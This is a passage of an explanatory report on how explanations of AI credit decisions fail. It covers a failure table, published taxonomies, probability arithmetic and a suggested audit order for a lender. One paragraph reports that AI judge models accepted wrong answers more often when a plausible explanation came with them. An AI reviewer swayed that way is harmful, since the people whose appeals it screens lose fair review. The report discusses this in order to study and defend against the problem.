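| Relevant | Hidden proxy: ethnicity gets no share, but a proxy disadvantages one group | Only neutral inputs appear, yet approval rates differ | Compare approval rates, and how common each input value is, by group | Deployer and developer | Deployment |
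| Relevant | Wrong target: the model predicts a poor substitute for what matters | The target is something like cost or arrests | Compare people with equal scores on the outcome that matters | Deployer and developer | Deployment |
| Relevant | Missing justification: an accurate account of a rule that nobody has defended | The letter contains only a calculation | Ask for evidence for each input and for less harmful alternatives | Deployer | Argued |
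| Delivered | Internal use only: engineers get explanations and applicants don't | Applicants get a standard letter | Ask who received the last ten explanations | Deployer | Deployment |
| Delivered | Secrecy: the deployer withholds how the system works | It cites trade secrets or an employee's nominal approval | Request an explanation as an applicant would | Regulator or court | Deployment |
| Understood | Unreadable explanation: the recipient can't interpret it | It contains weights or code | Ask lay readers which data counted and what would have changed the result | Deployer | Experiments |
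| Understood | False reassurance: explanations lead people to follow a biased model | Staff decisions move closer to the model's | Show explanations to randomly chosen staff and compare approvals by group | Deployer | Experiments |
| Understood | Blanket distrust: people overrule right and wrong recommendations alike | Overrides rise but accuracy doesn't | Compare the shares of right and wrong recommendations that staff overrule | Deployer | Experiments |
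| Usable | Diagnosis without repair: people know the cause but can't remove the harm | Reports name the same input every month | Ask what changed after the last report, then measure outcomes again | Developer, or a manager with authority | Deployment |
| Usable | Expired advice: recourse no longer works when someone follows it | People reapply as advised and the deployer refuses them again | Run last year's advice through today's model | Deployer | Partly proved; experiments |
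| Usable | Unequal burden: recourse demands more from one group | One group rarely succeeds on reapplying | Compare the average change that each group needs | Deployer and developer | Experiments |
| Usable | Unseen data error: the explanation accurately describes a decision based on wrong data | The letter gives advice but doesn't list the data | Check a random sample of refusals against original documents | Deployer | Argued |
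| Usable | Discouraged appeals: the explanation deters people who have a good case | Appeals fall after a new letter | Plant mistakes in test files and count who appeals | Deployer | Experiments |
| Consequences | Nobody with authority: no one who hears the complaint can change the system | Staff refer the complaint to one another | Ask who can change the model and when they last did | Deployer and vendor, by contract | Deployment |
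| Consequences | Isolated corrections: appeals fix single cases while the rule stays | The same ruling keeps recurring | Look for similar cases that nobody reopened | Appeal body or regulator | Deployment |
| Consequences | No legal claim: the reasons expose a practice that nobody can challenge | Regulators see the reasons and do nothing | Trace one complaint to a possible penalty | Legislature or court | Argued |

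These labels don't show how common a failure is. All the evidence in the table about untrue explanations comes from proofs and experiments, but explanations in deployed systems may be just as unreliable. An outsider can sometimes count refusals, but can rarely check an attribution without access to the model. Tests are still worth running where the label is weak, since checking a few files against the original documents takes little work.

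### Other lists of failures

Most published lists concentrate on whether an explanation is true and what people make of it. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe five failure modes:

- A tiny change in the input can change the explanation.
- An attacker can cause such a change on purpose.
- The explanation can be too incomplete to help.
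- The data can drift after the developer launches the model.
- People can assume that the model reasons as they do.

To illustrate the first, they added slight noise to an image of a handwritten 3. The model classified all three noisy copies correctly, but LIME produced quite different explanations for them. They also describe how lawmakers who demand explanations, companies that sell them and a trusting public can reinforce one another's false confidence. They do not cover comparing outcomes between groups or how someone who was refused could appeal.

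In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) use credit examples to illustrate seven defects: explanations can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. They link these to seven harms, some of which the table above omits, such as wasted money and leaks of private data or trade secrets. In one example, a card company spends a cent explaining each of 100 million transactions a day, or a million dollars daily, mostly on explanations that customers don't want. The risk of leaks also matters for accountability because it gives a lender a legitimate reason to withhold information that an applicant could use. But Martens and colleagues say little about the law, appeals or who must answer for a decision.

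*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) focuses on intent, distinguishing pitfalls, which are harmful effects that nobody intended, from dark patterns, which are deliberate tricks. In its case study, people watched three robots, one of which explained itself only with unlabelled numbers. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, while people without one took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence in the robot. Distinguishing pitfalls from dark patterns helps in choosing a remedy, because training designers won't stop a lender that profits from confusing people. It helps less with detection, since a reviewer can rarely see intent and would run the same tests either way. Ehsan and Riedl give only this case and leave a full classification to later research.

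Two newer lists are broader. Popoola and Sheppard list eight failures, including a model that looks fair to women and to an ethnic minority when each group is considered separately but is unfair to women in that minority. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe 13 problems in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, but they judge explanations mainly by whether users trust a system appropriately. They cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when using a biased AI with explanations. This suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from false reassurance.

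Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, begins roughly where the other lists end and describes five barriers, any one of which can block a challenge to a decision. A person may get no reasons, get reasons but no evidence to check them, have evidence but nowhere to take it, find an appeal body with no clear standards, or win but get no correction.

Some researchers would rather replace the model than repair its explanations. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues for systems whose reasoning people can inspect from the start. This could make explanations much more truthful and perhaps more relevant. But Robodebt ran for years even though anyone could have inspected its arithmetic.

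### How failures combine

An explanation that fails just one of the six conditions may achieve nothing, so small weaknesses add up quickly. Suppose each condition holds with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. The probability that all six hold is:

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, however. A careful lender will probably do well on most of them and a careless one badly. Suppose three quarters of lenders meet each condition with a probability of 95%, and the rest with a probability of 35%. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the probability that all six hold is much higher:

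0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ ≈ 0.55

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet, which lowers the share of explanations that meet all six. Simplifying an explanation can make it easier to understand but less accurate, and heavier penalties can give a lender more reason to choose a convenient baseline. If each condition holds for 80% of explanations, the share that meets all six could be anywhere from 0%, if every explanation fails at least one condition, to 80%, if the same fifth of explanations fail every condition.

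The 26% is therefore a poor estimate for any real lender, but multiplying the probabilities still helps show where effort is worthwhile. Suppose five conditions each have a 95% chance of holding and the sixth has a 20% chance, again independently. All six then hold about 15% of the time. Perfecting one of the five strong conditions raises this to 16%, while raising the weak one to 40% doubles it to 31%. A lender that ignores its appeals would gain very little from a better attribution method.

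### When one failure hides another

In the earlier comparison of refusal letters, a reassuring description of the model cut appeals by wrongly refused people from ten to six. If data errors caused all the wrong refusals and the lender learned of errors only through appeals, its count of known errors would also fall from ten to six, and managers might well conclude that the data had improved.

The lender could truthfully write in its letter that its model exists to protect people from debts they can't repay. *Denied by an Unexplainable Algorithm* reports a field experiment and several online ones on explanations that give only an algorithm's purpose. People considered these explanations fair, even though an algorithm with a fair purpose can work unfairly.

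The people a system harms most may also be less likely to complain. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which people from marginalised groups were less likely to challenge algorithmic explanations, because of social and institutional pressures. Most of the lender's complaints could therefore come from group A even if the postcode penalty mainly harms group B.

An explanation can also mislead whoever reviews the appeal. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI models that judged whether answers were correct. When a plausible explanation came with the answer, the models rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often and right answers about 11 points less often. Their accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were hardly affected. The experiment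 didn't involve appeals, but a lender that uses a language model to screen them should compare the model's verdicts with and without the original rationale.

Huang and Grote point out that the person contesting a decision has to find the error. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that decisions are right, and a reviewer needs some checks that don't depend on complaints. If 20% of refusals rest on wrong data, a reviewer who checks 15 random refusals against the original documents has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.8¹⁵).

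A repair can also make the figures look worse at first. If the lender replaces the reassuring letter with one that lists the data it used, more people will find mistakes, and appeals will probably rise. A manager who had promised fewer appeals might then withdraw the better letter.

### What to check first

A reviewer with only a few days can't run all 20 tests. A sensible order begins with checks that cover many people and matter however good the explanations are:

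1. Compare approval rates between groups, and error rates where the data allow it. Include combinations, such as women in group B.
2. Find out whether a refused person can appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision, and how recent appeals ended.
3. Check a random sample of refusals against the original documents.
4. Change protected attributes and suspected proxies, and run the model again.
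5. Compare the refusal letters with what these checks found.
6. Test how staff and applicants respond to the explanations.
7. Compare explanation methods and their fidelity for each group.

Group outcomes come first because they can reveal harm that no single applicant's letter shows. Combinations of sex and ethnicity also matter, because the averages for each can hide differences between them. For example, suppose a lender approves 80% of men in ethnic group A and women in ethnic group B, but 60% of women in group A and men in group B. If the four sets of applicants are equally large, the approval rate is 70% for both sexes and both ethnic groups.

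Popoola and Sheppard also start their six-step audit with group outcomes. They test the explanations in the next four steps and check whether people know how to contest a decision only in the sixth. This order suits a developer comparing models, but a deployed system is already refusing people, so its audit should check the appeal route much sooner.

Court cases give some support for this. Stewart analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people who had obtained some evidence about the system got a favourable result in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people who had none. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with evidence, 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none at all.

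As Stewart warns, strong cases may obtain evidence more easily, and lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. One researcher did all the coding, and counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Being able to make such claims may itself be a sign of a strong case. The figures are a reason to doubt that a better explanation is enough, but they don't show that access to evidence would help everyone.

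An appeal route can also exist in a policy without working in practice. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists three common obstacles: people don't learn about the decision, the explanation is inadequate, or they get too little information about how to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey of people affected by online platforms' content removals, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply. A reviewer should therefore read the policy and file a test appeal.

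The next two checks test the decisions themselves, giving the reviewer something to compare the letters with. A letter should also make clear how the model works and why it reached the decision. A letter that doesn't is unsuitable for contesting the decision, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the GDPR. Trials with staff come late because they can require thousands of decisions. Comparing explanation methods comes last because it matters mainly when someone relies on their output, and rerunning the model often answers the question more directly.

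This order of tests doesn't suit everyone. A developer who hasn't launched a model has no appeals to inspect and could begin by changing the model's inputs. A reviewer without group data can examine the appeal process while looking for that data. Equal approval rates across groups aren't enough to end the review, because differences in treatment can cancel out.

At the invented lender, the ratio between the two groups' approval rates is 0.74. The reviewer then files a test appeal for the applicant who had lived at the same address for 16 years, which the lender recorded as five. Staff only rerun the formula on the recorded data and reject the appeal, although the original documents show that the applicant qualified for a loan. Changing only the postcode would also have led to approval, and the letter about earning 4,000 euros reveals neither problem. Without using LIME, SHAP or a trial with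 loan officers, the reviewer can now tell the lender to approve the loan, look for other renewed leases, let appeal staff correct records, and either justify the postcode penalty or have the vendor remove it.
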